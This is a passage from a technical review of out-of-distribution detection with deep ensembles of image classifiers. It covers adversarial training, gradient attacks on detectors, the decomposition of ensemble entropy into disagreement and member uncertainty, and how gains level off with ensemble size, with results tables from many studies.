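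*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) reports the same pattern for eight ResNet-50 networks. Weak adversarial training made little difference to detection, but at strength 1, the detection error of MSP was 15.3% higher than for a normal network. The two studies credit the same earlier project for their adversarially trained networks, so they are not fully independent.

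The harm also appears on smaller images. *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine Learning* (2020) reports that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 severely reduced OOD detection. The training used pixel changes of up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, about three times the size recommended for deep ensembles. This seems to be partly because adversarial training changed the network's internal features. The features of CIFAR-10 and OOD images were clearly separate in the normal network but overlapped considerably in the adversarially trained one. A network that learns to ignore small differences between images may also lose some of the details that distinguish familiar objects from unfamiliar ones.

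The effect of adversarial training also depends on the kind of alteration used. *RobustBench* (2020), a benchmark of networks trained to resist attacks, found that OOD detection was worse than normal in networks trained against alterations that limit the change to each pixel, but about as good as normal in those trained against alterations with a limited ℓ2 norm. The fast gradient sign step limits the change to each pixel, although 1% is a mild setting.

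Image size may help explain why adversarial training looks better on digits than on photographs. Changing each of an image's D pixel values by 1% of their range moves the image by 0.01 × √D in the ℓ2 norm, which is 0.28 for an MNIST digit, 0.55 for a CIFAR-10 or SVHN image and 3.9 for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. The last figure is well above the strength of 1 at which the ResNet-50 networks got worse, so 1% is probably a poor default for large images. The comparison is loose, though, because those networks trained against stronger attacks that search over several steps.

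### When false alarms must be rare

*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Epistemic Uncertainty Adversarial Training* (Everett, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) uses a stricter test. It counts only thresholds that flag at most 1% of familiar images, because people stop trusting a detector that often raises false alarms. The score is the area under this part of the ROC curve, rescaled so that guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Doubling the score and subtracting 1 gives roughly the average share of OOD inputs caught at these thresholds, so a score of 0.53 means the detector catches about 6% of them.

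Each ensemble had five convolutional networks. Everett and colleagues also ran each network ten times with dropout, which gave 50 predictions per image, and used the mutual information among them as the OOD score. They compared three ways of training:

1. Plain training, on unaltered images.
2. Label-based adversarial training, on equal numbers of clean images and images altered by the fast gradient sign method. The size of the change varied randomly from 0 to 0.02, on a scale where pixel values usually run from 0 to 1.
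3. Their own method, which alters images to change the ensemble's disagreement instead of its loss.

Their method makes an altered image x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ U(x)), where U is the mutual information. The minus sign moves the image in the direction that makes the networks agree more. Training then pushes the other way, by adding this penalty to the ordinary loss on clean images:

5 × [(U(x′) − U(x)) / ln K − ε/0.02]²

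The penalty is zero when disagreement, measured by mutual information, grows in proportion to the size of the change to the image. With ten classes and ε = 0.01, which is half the maximum ε, the mutual information should be higher on the altered image than on the original by half of ln 10, or about 1.15. Label-based training does nearly the opposite, because it rewards every network for staying confident in the original label. The penalty also addresses the gap in the smoothing argument more directly, because it trains the ensemble to become less certain as inputs move away from the training data.

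The scores for unaltered OOD inputs were:

| Trained on | OOD inputs | Plain | Label-based | Disagreement-based |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| MNIST | Random noise | 0.53 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Random noise | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
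| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| SVHN | Random noise | 0.89 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Adaptiope (everyday objects) | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Random noise | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

The plain ensemble trained on MNIST missed almost all of the random noise when the allowed false-alarm rate on familiar images was below about 1%. It detected noise well at higher rates, so an ordinary AUROC would not have revealed the problem. The plain ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, however, caught nearly all the noise.

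Label-based adversarial training improved detection in five rows, made no difference in one and worsened it in four. It helped in all four rows where the training data was MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, and hurt in all three rows where both the familiar and the unfamiliar images were colour photographs. These results are consistent with the original ablation and with the studies of single networks.

Everett and colleagues also tested the label-based adversarial ensemble with dropout switched off for prediction, which they call a deep ensemble. It did much worse, scoring only 0.53 on noise after training on CIFAR-10. Because this ensemble was trained with dropout and adversarial examples, the study does not show how an ordinary deep ensemble, trained without either, would do at such low false alarm rates.

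Disagreement-based training beat plain training in eight of the ten rows, but it lowered accuracy by 5% on CIFAR-10, 7% on the ImageNet classes, and no more than 2% elsewhere. Because the mutual information depends on all the networks, they also have to train together, which removes the independence that makes deep ensembles simple.

Adversarial training could also make the ensemble raise false alarms on familiar images with slight noise or compression. The method trains the ensemble to disagree strongly about some images altered by 2% per pixel, a change that is barely visible. The comparison does not measure this risk, because all the familiar images in the test were unaltered. Anyone considering the method should test for such false alarms first.

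### OOD inputs altered to look familiar

An attacker who knows the detector can compute the gradient of its OOD score and change an unfamiliar image to lower that score. Strong attacks take many small steps and keep the total change within a limit. Detectors based on a single network have almost no resistance to this. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, ran a 40-step attack on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the AUROC in percent, averaged over the OOD test sets:

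| Largest change per pixel (0 to 255 scale) | MSP | Energy | MSP with their defence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 57.8 | 55.2 | 77.7 |
| 4 | 25.1 | 22.9 | 70.0 |
| 8 | 3.8 | 3.2 | 52.7 |

An AUROC of 3.8% means the detector scored an altered OOD image as more in-distribution than a CIFAR-10 image about 96% of the time.

Their defence scores 25 noisy copies of each image and combines the median score with a measure of how much the scores vary. Against the largest changes, it only brings the detector back to about chance. The attacks in the table targeted the original score, so an attack designed for the defended score would be a harder test.

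Larger and better networks remain vulnerable to adversarial attacks on out-of-distribution detection. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, attacked a large vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100 and used to detect CIFAR-10 images as out-of-distribution. Changing pixel values by at most 1 on the 0-to-255 scale reduced the AUROC of MSP from 94.3% to 27.5%. The most robust score he tested, based on the distance between an image's features and those of the training data, fell from 97.1% to 71.8%.

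Fort found that averaging several detectors and choosing the right score were the two most effective protections against attack, but concluded that even the strongest detectors remained severely vulnerable. An attacker needs no new technique against an ensemble and can just use the gradient of the averaged score.

A rough calculation shows that averaging makes the attack harder without preventing it. The gradient of an average is the average of the members' gradients. If five members have gradients of equal length in unrelated directions, the average gradient is 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 times as long as each one. For small changes, the attacker then needs a change about 2.2 times as large to lower the score by the same amount, or less if the members' gradients are similar. This protection is limited because an invisible change often stays invisible when its size is doubled.

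Everett and colleagues' results for altered inputs agree with this. They changed OOD images by up to 0.02 in a single step, in the direction that lowers the ensemble's disagreement, and again allowed at most 1% false alarms:

| Trained on → OOD inputs | Plain, unaltered | Plain, altered | Disagreement-based, unaltered | Disagreement-based, altered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST → Fashion-MNIST | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
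| Fashion-MNIST → MNIST | 0.97 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet classes → Adaptiope | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

The plain ensembles lost most of their ability to detect OOD inputs, and label-based adversarial training did not help. On these five pairs its scores for altered inputs were between 0.50 and 0.64. This training teaches a network to label altered in-distribution images, such as cats, but not to recognise altered OOD images, such as apples.

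Disagreement-based training held up much better, but Everett and colleagues tested it against the same single-step attack used in training and left stronger, repeated attacks to later work. In the CIFAR-10 row, altered house numbers were, oddly, easier to detect than unaltered ones. The ensemble may have learned to respond to traces of that attack, which a different attack might not leave.

Defences for OOD detectors have often failed under stronger tests. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (2022) reports that almost all the defended detectors it re-examined did worse than guessing once the attack could make larger changes to both in-distribution and OOD images. The paper argues that a robust detector has to train on altered versions of both kinds. ALOE, the training method from *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, also combines adversarial training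 with example outliers. It detected altered inputs much better than earlier methods, with almost the same accuracy on clean images. Both approaches need OOD images at training time, which the deep ensemble recipe does not use, and those images may not resemble what an attacker will send.

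## Why does an ensemble detect unfamiliar inputs better than one network?

There are two main explanations for why an ensemble detects unfamiliar inputs better than one network. The older and more intuitive one is that the members disagree about unfamiliar inputs, which provides a warning signal that a single network lacks. The other is that each member makes its own detection errors, and averaging cancels some of them. On large photographs, the evidence favours the second explanation.

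### Why members might disagree

All members learn the same labels for the same training images, so they make similar predictions on those images and others like them. Training doesn't force their predictions to match on inputs far from the training data, where their random starting weights matter more. If this explanation is right, disagreement between members should be a sign of an unfamiliar input.

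For example, the curves y = x and y = x³ both pass through (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), so data at those three points fit both equally well. At x = 3, the first curve gives 3 and the second gives 27. But different values can still lead to the same class. If two classifiers used these curves and chose between two classes by the sign of y, they would agree at every x.

*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, similarly points out that an ensemble never explicitly compares an input with the training inputs. Disagreement among its members therefore helps only if they respond differently to unfamiliar inputs, which only experiments can show.

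On small images, the members of an ensemble disagree more when the input is unfamiliar. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) reports that deep ensembles had an average disagreement of 0.037 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.176 on heavily corrupted versions and 0.277 on SVHN house numbers.

### Separate runs reach different solutions

The loss landscape is the training loss pictured as height above the space of all possible weights. Training moves a network downhill from its starting weights, and it can end up in many different low places. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, tested whether networks that end in different places also make different predictions. They might not, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the predictions.

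One experiment measured how often two convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 predicted different classes for the same image. Snapshots from a single training run made largely similar predictions. Networks trained from different starting weights disagreed much more often, and their final weight vectors were nearly at right angles to each other.

Fort and colleagues also tried four ways to get varied networks from a single trained one, which takes less computation than training several. They applied dropout, moved the weights in random directions, and drew new weights from two kinds of Gaussian distribution fitted to the weights from the last part of training. All four methods produced networks whose predictions stayed close to those of the original.

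Less accurate networks disagree more because they make more mistakes, so diversity in this comparison is the rate of disagreement divided by the error rate. If a network with 90% accuracy disagrees with the original on 8% of images, its diversity is 0.08/0.10 = 0.8. Separately trained networks had a better combination of accuracy and diversity than any of the four alternatives, and the gap was wider for harder datasets and more powerful networks. This may explain why Monte Carlo dropout, which also makes variants of one network, was often overconfident on letters and other unknown classes.

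These results show that separate training produces different functions, but not that those functions differ enough on unfamiliar inputs, and little enough on familiar ones, for disagreement to be a good OOD score.

### Splitting the ensemble's entropy

Rearranging the definition of mutual information splits the ensemble's entropy into two parts:

entropy of the average = average entropy of the members + mutual information

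The average entropy measures how unsure the members are individually. Two pairs of members can have the same total for opposite reasons:

| Member 1 | Member 2 | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

Both pairs average to (0.5, 0.5), which has the highest possible entropy for two classes, ln 2 = 0.693. The members in the first row confidently predict different classes, while those in the second row agree because each assigns both classes a probability of 0.5. An unfamiliar input that leaves every member unsure in this way therefore produces no disagreement, even though each member's high entropy is a clear warning sign.

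Mutual information is also the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between each member's prediction and the ensemble's. For the first row, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.368 for member 1, and the same for member 2. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues summed these divergences instead of averaging them, which gives M times the mutual information and ranks inputs in the same order.

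Mutual information has a smaller range than entropy when there are many classes. For an ensemble of M members, it cannot exceed ln M, which is 1.61 for five members, while the average entropy with 200 classes can reach ln 200 = 5.30. With K classes, mutual information also cannot exceed ln K minus the average entropy, so it must be small when the members are very unsure.

Even when disagreement between members rises as expected, it may account for less than half of the rise in the ensemble's entropy. In the CIFAR-10 results from *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, heavy corruption raised the ensemble's entropy from 0.136 to 0.593. Disagreement accounted for 0.139 of that increase, or about 30%, and the rest came from individual members' predictions becoming less certain.

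### Disagreement as a score on ImageNet

Xia and Bouganis, who compared MSP, entropy and energy on single networks, also combined five of those networks and tested the two parts of the ensemble's entropy separately. The networks were ResNet-50s trained on 200 ImageNet classes, and the nine OOD test sets were similar ImageNet classes, objects from Caltech-256, OpenImage-O, iNaturalist, Textures, frames from colonoscopy videos, microscope images of colorectal cancer, random noise and ImageNet-O, a set of images that fool classifiers. The table gives averages over the nine sets, in percent:

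| Score | Networks | FPR@95 | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 1 | 66.6 | 84.5 |
| Entropy | 1 | 62.1 | 86.0 |
| Energy | 1 | 47.7 | 88.6 |
| MSP of the average | 5 | 63.5 | 86.7 |
| Entropy of the average | 5 | 58.0 | 88.2 |
| Average entropy | 5 | 57.5 | 88.1 |
| Mutual information | 5 | 78.8 | 83.5 |
| Average energy | 5 | 43.4 | 90.2 |

Mutual information did worst on both measures, even though it used five networks. Its FPR@95 was nearly 17 points higher than that of one network's entropy. On iNaturalist the gap was about 31 points, 90.1% against 59.2%.

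The average of the members' entropies does not include their disagreement, but it detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as the entropy of their average prediction, which does. This suggests that disagreement is not the main benefit of an ensemble, since leaving it out should otherwise have removed most of the improvement over a single network. Leaving it out improved detection on iNaturalist, where the FPR@95 fell from 57.2% to 52.3%, but made detection worse on Textures.

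Xia and Bouganis found that disagreement detected unfamiliar images poorly because the members' own uncertainty detected them well. Every member was often unsure about an unfamiliar image, which left little room for disagreement. Suppose all five networks spread their probability evenly over the same ten classes for a photograph of a plant. The entropy is ln 10 = 2.30 and the mutual information is 0. On a familiar but ambiguous image, two groups of members might give the opposing predictions in the first row of the earlier table, with an entropy of 0.69 and mutual information of 0.37. Ranking by entropy correctly places the plant above the familiar image, while ranking by mutual information reverses the order.

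Disagreement also added little information beyond the average entropy. On most test sets, familiar and unfamiliar images with the same average entropy had similar mutual information.

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern for new images of known classes. They measured uncertainty as 1 − Σₖ pₖ², which, like entropy, splits into the members' own uncertainty and their disagreement, measured here by the variance between members. For the opposing pair in the table, 0.18 of the total 0.5 comes from the members' own uncertainty and 0.32 from disagreement.

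Abe and colleagues tested ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. The members disagreed more on shifted images than on the original test images. But among images with the same average member uncertainty, the difference in disagreement was only a few percentage points or not statistically significant. They conclude that disagreement does not explain why ensembles are more uncertain on shifted data, and that a larger single network can offer the same benefits. Their test sets had no new classes, so the study is only indirect evidence about OOD detection as Xia and Bouganis measured it.

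### How averaging cancels detection errors

Xia and Bouganis propose a simpler explanation. Each network, together with a score such as entropy, is a detector that classifies inputs as familiar or unfamiliar. Separately trained networks make mistakes on different images, so averaging their scores corrects some of the mistakes, much as averaging predictions improves ordinary classification.

For example, suppose two networks score one familiar image and two unfamiliar ones:

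| | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image 1 | Unfamiliar image 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Network B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Each network scores one of the two unfamiliar images below the familiar one, so its AUROC is 50%. The averaged scores rank both unfamiliar images above the familiar one, so their AUROC is 100%. The detector does not use the size of the networks' disagreement as a sign that an image is unfamiliar.

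Xia and Bouganis support this explanation with Jensen's inequality. They rescale each member's score Uₘ(x) into a probability that the input is OOD, aUₘ(x) + b, so that averaging scores is the same as averaging these probabilities. Let Pₘ be the probability that member m gives to the correct answer, whether that is "ID" or "OOD". Because the negative logarithm is a convex function,

−ln[(1/M) Σₘ Pₘ] ≤ (1/M) Σₘ (−ln Pₘ)

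The left side is the ensemble's log loss as a detector, and the right side is the average loss of its members. For the same reason, an ensemble's cross-entropy loss as a classifier is never higher than its members' average.

This inequality is weaker than it may seem, because it applies to log loss and not to FPR@95 or AUROC. Suppose three members give an unfamiliar image OOD probabilities of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, and the detector flags anything above 0.5. Two of the three members would flag it, but their average is 0.43, so the ensemble misses it. The ensemble's log loss is still lower than the members' average, at 0.84 against 1.11. The inequality also compares the ensemble only with the members' average loss, so the best member may still have a lower loss than the ensemble.

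The measurements are therefore better evidence than the inequality. Averaging reduced the mean FPR@95 from 62.1% to 57.5% for entropy and from 47.7% to 43.4% for energy. The similar gains suggest averaging could improve many scores, including those that don't use softmax probabilities.

Averaging does not remove errors that the networks share. Suppose unfamiliar images score 1.5 units higher on average than familiar ones. Each score also includes one error that all networks share for that image and another that is independent for each network. If both errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, averaging five networks raises the AUROC from 77% to 83%, but adding more networks cannot raise it above 86%.

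The networks seem to share the energy score's weakness on the ImageNet classes most similar to the training classes. Averaging raised the energy score's AUROC on those classes by only 1.6 points, to 77.6%, which was still below the AUROC of one network's entropy.

### How much detection varies between networks

If ensemble members make different detection errors, networks with the same accuracy could differ greatly as detectors. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) found such differences in *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They trained five DenseNet-121 networks on ImageNet-1K with different random seeds. The networks' accuracies were almost identical, between 74.25% and 74.46%.

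The table gives FPR@95 on iNaturalist, in percent, with ID as the positive class. GradNorm uses the size of the network's gradients, Mahalanobis measures how far an image's features are from those of the training data, and RankFeat removes the dominant component of the features before computing a score.

| Score | Range over five networks | Average of single networks | Average of four-network ensembles |
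| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 55.7–61.0 | 58.4 | 53.4 |
| Energy | 52.9–60.9 | 55.3 | 49.2 |
| GradNorm | 66.9–77.1 | 71.5 | 67.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 88.4–93.3 | 91.0 | 81.5 |
| RankFeat | 46.6–84.7 | 63.1 | 40.9 |

The best detector also depended on the network. Energy beat RankFeat by 31 points on one network but lost to it by 14 on another. Testing detectors on only one trained network could therefore produce the wrong ranking.

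Fang and colleagues built the ensembles by averaging the networks' logits or features, then computed the score. This improved detection with every score in the table, most of all with RankFeat, which varied most between networks. Averaging also reduced RankFeat's standard deviation from 14.0 to 5.4 points. That reduction overstates the gain in reliability, because any two sets of four networks drawn from the same five share at least three members.

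The benefit is not limited to convolutional networks. With vision transformers, averaging two networks reduced energy's FPR@95 on iNaturalist from 59.3% to 49.0%.

Fang and colleagues also made ensembles by adding small random changes to the weights of one trained network. These helped less than ensembles of separately trained networks, which fits the earlier finding that variants of one network make similar predictions. Their mathematical proof that ensembles help concerns the accuracy of linear classifiers when known classes shift, so it provides little evidence about detecting new classes.

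### When disagreement is the better signal

Disagreement can still be useful when unfamiliar inputs make the members confident in different classes. In Xia and Bouganis's comparison, mutual information did best only on ImageNet-O, a set of unfamiliar images chosen because a trained ResNet classified them confidently. They suggest that these images make each member more confident, so the members can disagree more.

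Disagreement may also help when the familiar data are noisy. Ambiguous familiar inputs have high entropy and can look like OOD inputs, but mutual information leaves out the members' own uncertainty. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) tested an ensemble of five networks on hospital records, with intensive-care patients as the familiar data and newborns as the OOD data. Mutual information had an AUROC of 75.2%, compared with 70.1% for MSP. These results come from a single trained ensemble, so the gap could change with other random seeds.

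*Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) also found mutual information more informative for OOD detection, this time with ensembles of large pre-trained networks. A deep ensemble's mutual information was on average 3.2 times as high on unfamiliar images as on familiar ones. Such a ratio alone is weak evidence, because AUROC also depends on how much the scores vary within each group. In the hospital test, the variance between members had a higher ratio than mutual information (2.72 against 2.32) but a very slightly lower AUROC.

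The same study of pre-trained networks found MSP better than mutual information at finding misclassified familiar images. Many of these mistakes come from ambiguous images that leave every member unsure. In *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, Bernardino and Aparicio (2026) simulated a team that can review only 10% of an ensemble's decisions. Choosing cases by disagreement caught 13 to 65 percentage points fewer errors than choosing by entropy.

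Their mathematical model also distinguishes detecting errors from detecting shifted inputs. It assumes that members' logits are more scattered on shifted inputs. Under this assumption, adding members makes shifted inputs easier to recognise from the scatter, but the extra information about which predictions are wrong shrinks in proportion to 1/M, where M is the number of members. Disagreement could therefore be a good OOD score but a poor guide to errors. Xia and Bouganis's results suggest that the assumption often fails for large photographs.

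Other methods change how disagreement is measured or how it is trained. *Logit Disagreement* (2025) proposes measuring how much the largest logit varies between sampled networks, instead of how much their probabilities differ. Like the energy score, this keeps information about the overall level of the logits. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) trains several output layers to disagree on inputs away from the training data. On satellite images, this raised the AUROC of mutual information by 2.1 to 2.7 points for one type of network.

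When there are no OOD examples to test on, the entropy of the averaged prediction is a safer choice than mutual information for an ordinary ensemble, because it also rises when every member makes an uncertain prediction.

### Confidence far from the training data

Neither disagreement nor averaging guarantees that an ensemble will be uncertain about extreme inputs. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a related result for single networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged.

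1. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and its logits are linear functions of the input within each one.
2. Multiplying an input by a growing number α moves it outward in a straight line, which eventually enters one region and never leaves it.
3. Within that region, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. Unless the highest rates are tied, one logit pulls ever further ahead of the others, and the softmax probability of its class approaches 1.

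For example, suppose the logits in the outer region are 2α + 1 and α + 3, so the first minus the second is α − 2. The classifier gives each class a probability of 50% at α = 2, but it gives the first class 99.97% at α = 10. Dividing the logits by a constant temperature above 1 only increases the α at which the classifier reaches this confidence.

If five such networks settle on the same class, the ensemble's entropy and mutual information both approach 0. If three settle on one class and two on another, both quantities approach 0.673. In either case, moving the input still further away then barely changes these values.

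Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, proved that this levelling off happens in ensembles when one input feature grows without limit, provided that every logit of every member keeps responding to the feature. The proof covers MSP, entropy, mutual information and the variance between members. Ulmer and Cinà conclude that these scores cannot reliably detect OOD inputs.

The theorem alone does not establish this, because a score can level off at a high value, as with the three-to-two split. Detection fails when the members extrapolate in the same way. In Ulmer and Cinà's experiments on a two-dimensional toy dataset, an ordinary ensemble's uncertainty was constant over large regions. The problem was less apparent in an ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ.

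These results matter most for data such as medical measurements, where a value can fall far outside the training range. Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range.

Some classifiers become unsure far from their training data. Hein and colleagues proved this for radial basis function networks, whose logits depend on the distance to each training example. Far from all the examples, every logit approaches 0, so each of the K classes gets a probability close to 1/K.

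### Uncertain labels and unfamiliar inputs

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object more generally that a classifier's uncertainty measures how hard it is to choose among the known classes, while detection requires determining whether the input came from a different source. A classifier can be uncertain about an input from the same source as its training data and confident about one from a different source.

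A familiar image can be hard to label when it shows objects from several classes. Li and colleagues found that classifiers were much less certain about ImageNet photographs of this kind than about other familiar images. The AUROC for separating these photographs from unfamiliar ones was only around 60%.

A classifier can confidently label an unfamiliar image. Across 14 ImageNet classifiers, when scores computed from the logits accepted 95% of familiar images, they also accepted over 60% of OOD images on average. In a smaller test, Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, because its training had never required it to tell them apart. Training five such networks would probably not help much, since all of them could separate the three classes using features that cats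 and dogs share.

Li and colleagues extend the objection to epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more data can reduce. They argue that with unlimited familiar data, a model would become certain of its weights and have no epistemic uncertainty left. Unfamiliar inputs would still exist, so epistemic uncertainty cannot be the same thing as being OOD. They illustrate this with a Bayesian model of a network's last layer, which got worse at detecting OOD inputs as its training set grew.

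This last argument is less convincing for deep ensembles than for the model in the experiment. That model is a single linear layer on fixed features, so enough data can determine its weights and therefore its predictions everywhere. Full networks can agree on all familiar images and still differ on others, just as the curves y = x and y = x³ meet at three points and differ everywhere else. Training on additional familiar images would not necessarily remove those differences. The broader objection still applies, because ordinary training does not require the members, individually or as a group, to be uncertain about an unfamiliar input.

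## How much does detection improve, and how many networks does it take?

A deep ensemble usually raises the AUROC for OOD detection by a few points over a single network of the same kind, and most of the gain comes from the first five networks. On some data the gain is too small to measure. Classification accuracy also improves, and the effect of the number of networks is clearest there.

### Accuracy on ImageNet

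Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested ensembles of one to ten convolutional Inception networks on familiar ImageNet images. Top-1 error is the ordinary error rate. Top-5 error counts a prediction as wrong only if the five most probable classes don't include the correct one. The Brier score is summed over all thousand classes. Lower is better in every column.

| Networks | Top-1 error (%) | Top-5 error (%) | Log loss | Brier score |
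| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 22.17 | 6.13 | 0.959 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 20.46 | 5.27 | 0.867 | 0.294 |
| 3 | 19.71 | 4.96 | 0.836 | 0.286 |
| 4 | 19.33 | 4.72 | 0.818 | 0.282 |
| 5 | 19.10 | 4.64 | 0.809 | 0.280 |
| 6 | 18.99 | 4.53 | 0.803 | 0.278 |
| 7 | 18.86 | 4.49 | 0.797 | 0.277 |
| 8 | 18.77 | 4.43 | 0.794 | 0.276 |
| 9 | 18.73 | 4.37 | 0.791 | 0.276 |
| 10 | 18.68 | 4.36 | 0.789 | 0.275 |

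Adding four networks to the first reduces top-1 error by 3.06 points, and adding five more reduces it by another 0.43. The second network accounts for more than half of the 3.06 points.

### Why later networks add less

The Brier score is a squared error, so its diminishing return follows from a short calculation. Take one image and one class, and let t be 1 if the class is correct and 0 if it is not. A trained network gives the class a probability that depends partly on the random seed. Over many training runs, this probability has some mean μ and variance v. The average of M independent runs has the same mean but a variance of v/M, so its expected squared error is

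(μ − t)² + v/M

Summing this over the classes and averaging over the images gives a Brier score of the form A + B/M. A is the error that all training runs share, which averaging the networks' predictions cannot remove. B is the error from the randomness of training. Two networks remove half of B, five remove 80% and ten remove 90%.

Fitting this formula to the first and last rows of the table gives A = 0.270 and B = 0.047. With these values, the formula matches the eight rows in between to three decimal places. Even an unlimited number of networks would only lower the Brier score from 0.275 to about 0.270.

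The formula is not exact for error rates or AUROC, but the same reasoning applies. In the earlier example with Gaussian errors, where five networks reached an AUROC of 83%, ten would reach only 84%.

### Detection with larger ensembles

OOD detection performance, measured directly, also levels off at about five networks. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) gives these AUROCs, in percent, for ensembles of different sizes. The largest ensemble had ten networks for CIFAR-100 and nine for ImageNet.

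| Trained on | Test set | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 or 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN (house numbers) | 82.3 | 82.4 | 82.9 | 82.7 | 82.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN (scenes) | 85.1 | 85.9 | 86.5 | 87.1 | 87.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Smooth (synthetic images) | 83.7 | 83.4 | 83.7 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-O | 49.8 | 50.8 | 51.9 | 52.1 | 52.6 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R | 84.7 | 85.3 | 85.8 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

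Going from five networks to nine or ten raises the AUROC by at most 0.7 points. On two of the sets it lowers the AUROC slightly, but the drops are within the variation between repeated runs. ImageNet-R consists of paintings, toys and other renditions of known classes, so it tests a change of appearance rather than new classes.

ImageNet-O is a set of unfamiliar images chosen to fool a trained classifier. The networks share an error on these images, so nine networks together detect them barely better than guessing would.

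Other scores can gain slightly more from extra networks. One of them, the credal wrapper, is based on the range of the members' predictions:

1. For each class, take the lowest and the highest probability that any member gives it.
2. Find the smallest and the largest entropy that a prediction within these ranges could have.
3. Use the difference between the two entropies as the OOD score.

For example, if two members give the first of two classes probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, the entropy can range from 0.325 to 0.693, so the score is the difference, 0.368. The mutual information of the same two predictions is 0.102.

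In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026), doubling the ensemble from five networks to ten raised the credal wrapper's AUROC on each of five OOD test sets, but only by 0.7 to 1.0 points. On CIFAR-100 photographs, for example, it rose from 90.5% to 91.2%.

Mutual information remains a worse score than MSP or entropy even when the ensemble is larger. *Self-Distribution Distillation* (2022) tested this with networks trained on CIFAR-100, and all the scores improved as the ensemble grew, with diminishing returns. Adding networks might have been expected to help mutual information most, because five networks give only a rough estimate of how much they disagree.

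In the same experiments, adding networks improved accuracy and log loss but increased calibration error, because the averaged predictions became underconfident. The natural remedy is to fit one temperature to the whole ensemble, as in Fredsgaard and Schmidt's joint scaling. With Monte Carlo dropout, more samples improved accuracy but hardly affected OOD detection.

Five networks is therefore a sensible default, though accuracy alone is a weaker reason to choose it. *Robust Distribution-Aware Ensemble Learning for Multi-Sensor Systems* uses five because accuracy on familiar sensor data stopped improving there. Accuracy and detection can level off at different ensemble sizes, so it helps to measure detection as well when building a detector.

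### Corrupted images and house numbers

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) did more than any other study to establish ensembles as the standard for comparison, though it dealt mainly with known classes under new conditions. It compared ensembles of ten networks with several methods that need less computation, using 20-layer residual networks for CIFAR-10 and 50-layer ones for ImageNet. The test images had 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each, giving 80 corrupted versions of each test set.

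The table gives the median over the corrupted versions. Lower is better for both measures.

| Method | CIFAR-10 calibration error | CIFAR-10 Brier score | ImageNet calibration error | ImageNet Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One network | 0.127 | 0.425 | 0.102 | 0.733 |
| One network, temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.392 | 0.072 | 0.726 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.349 | 0.043 | 0.754 |
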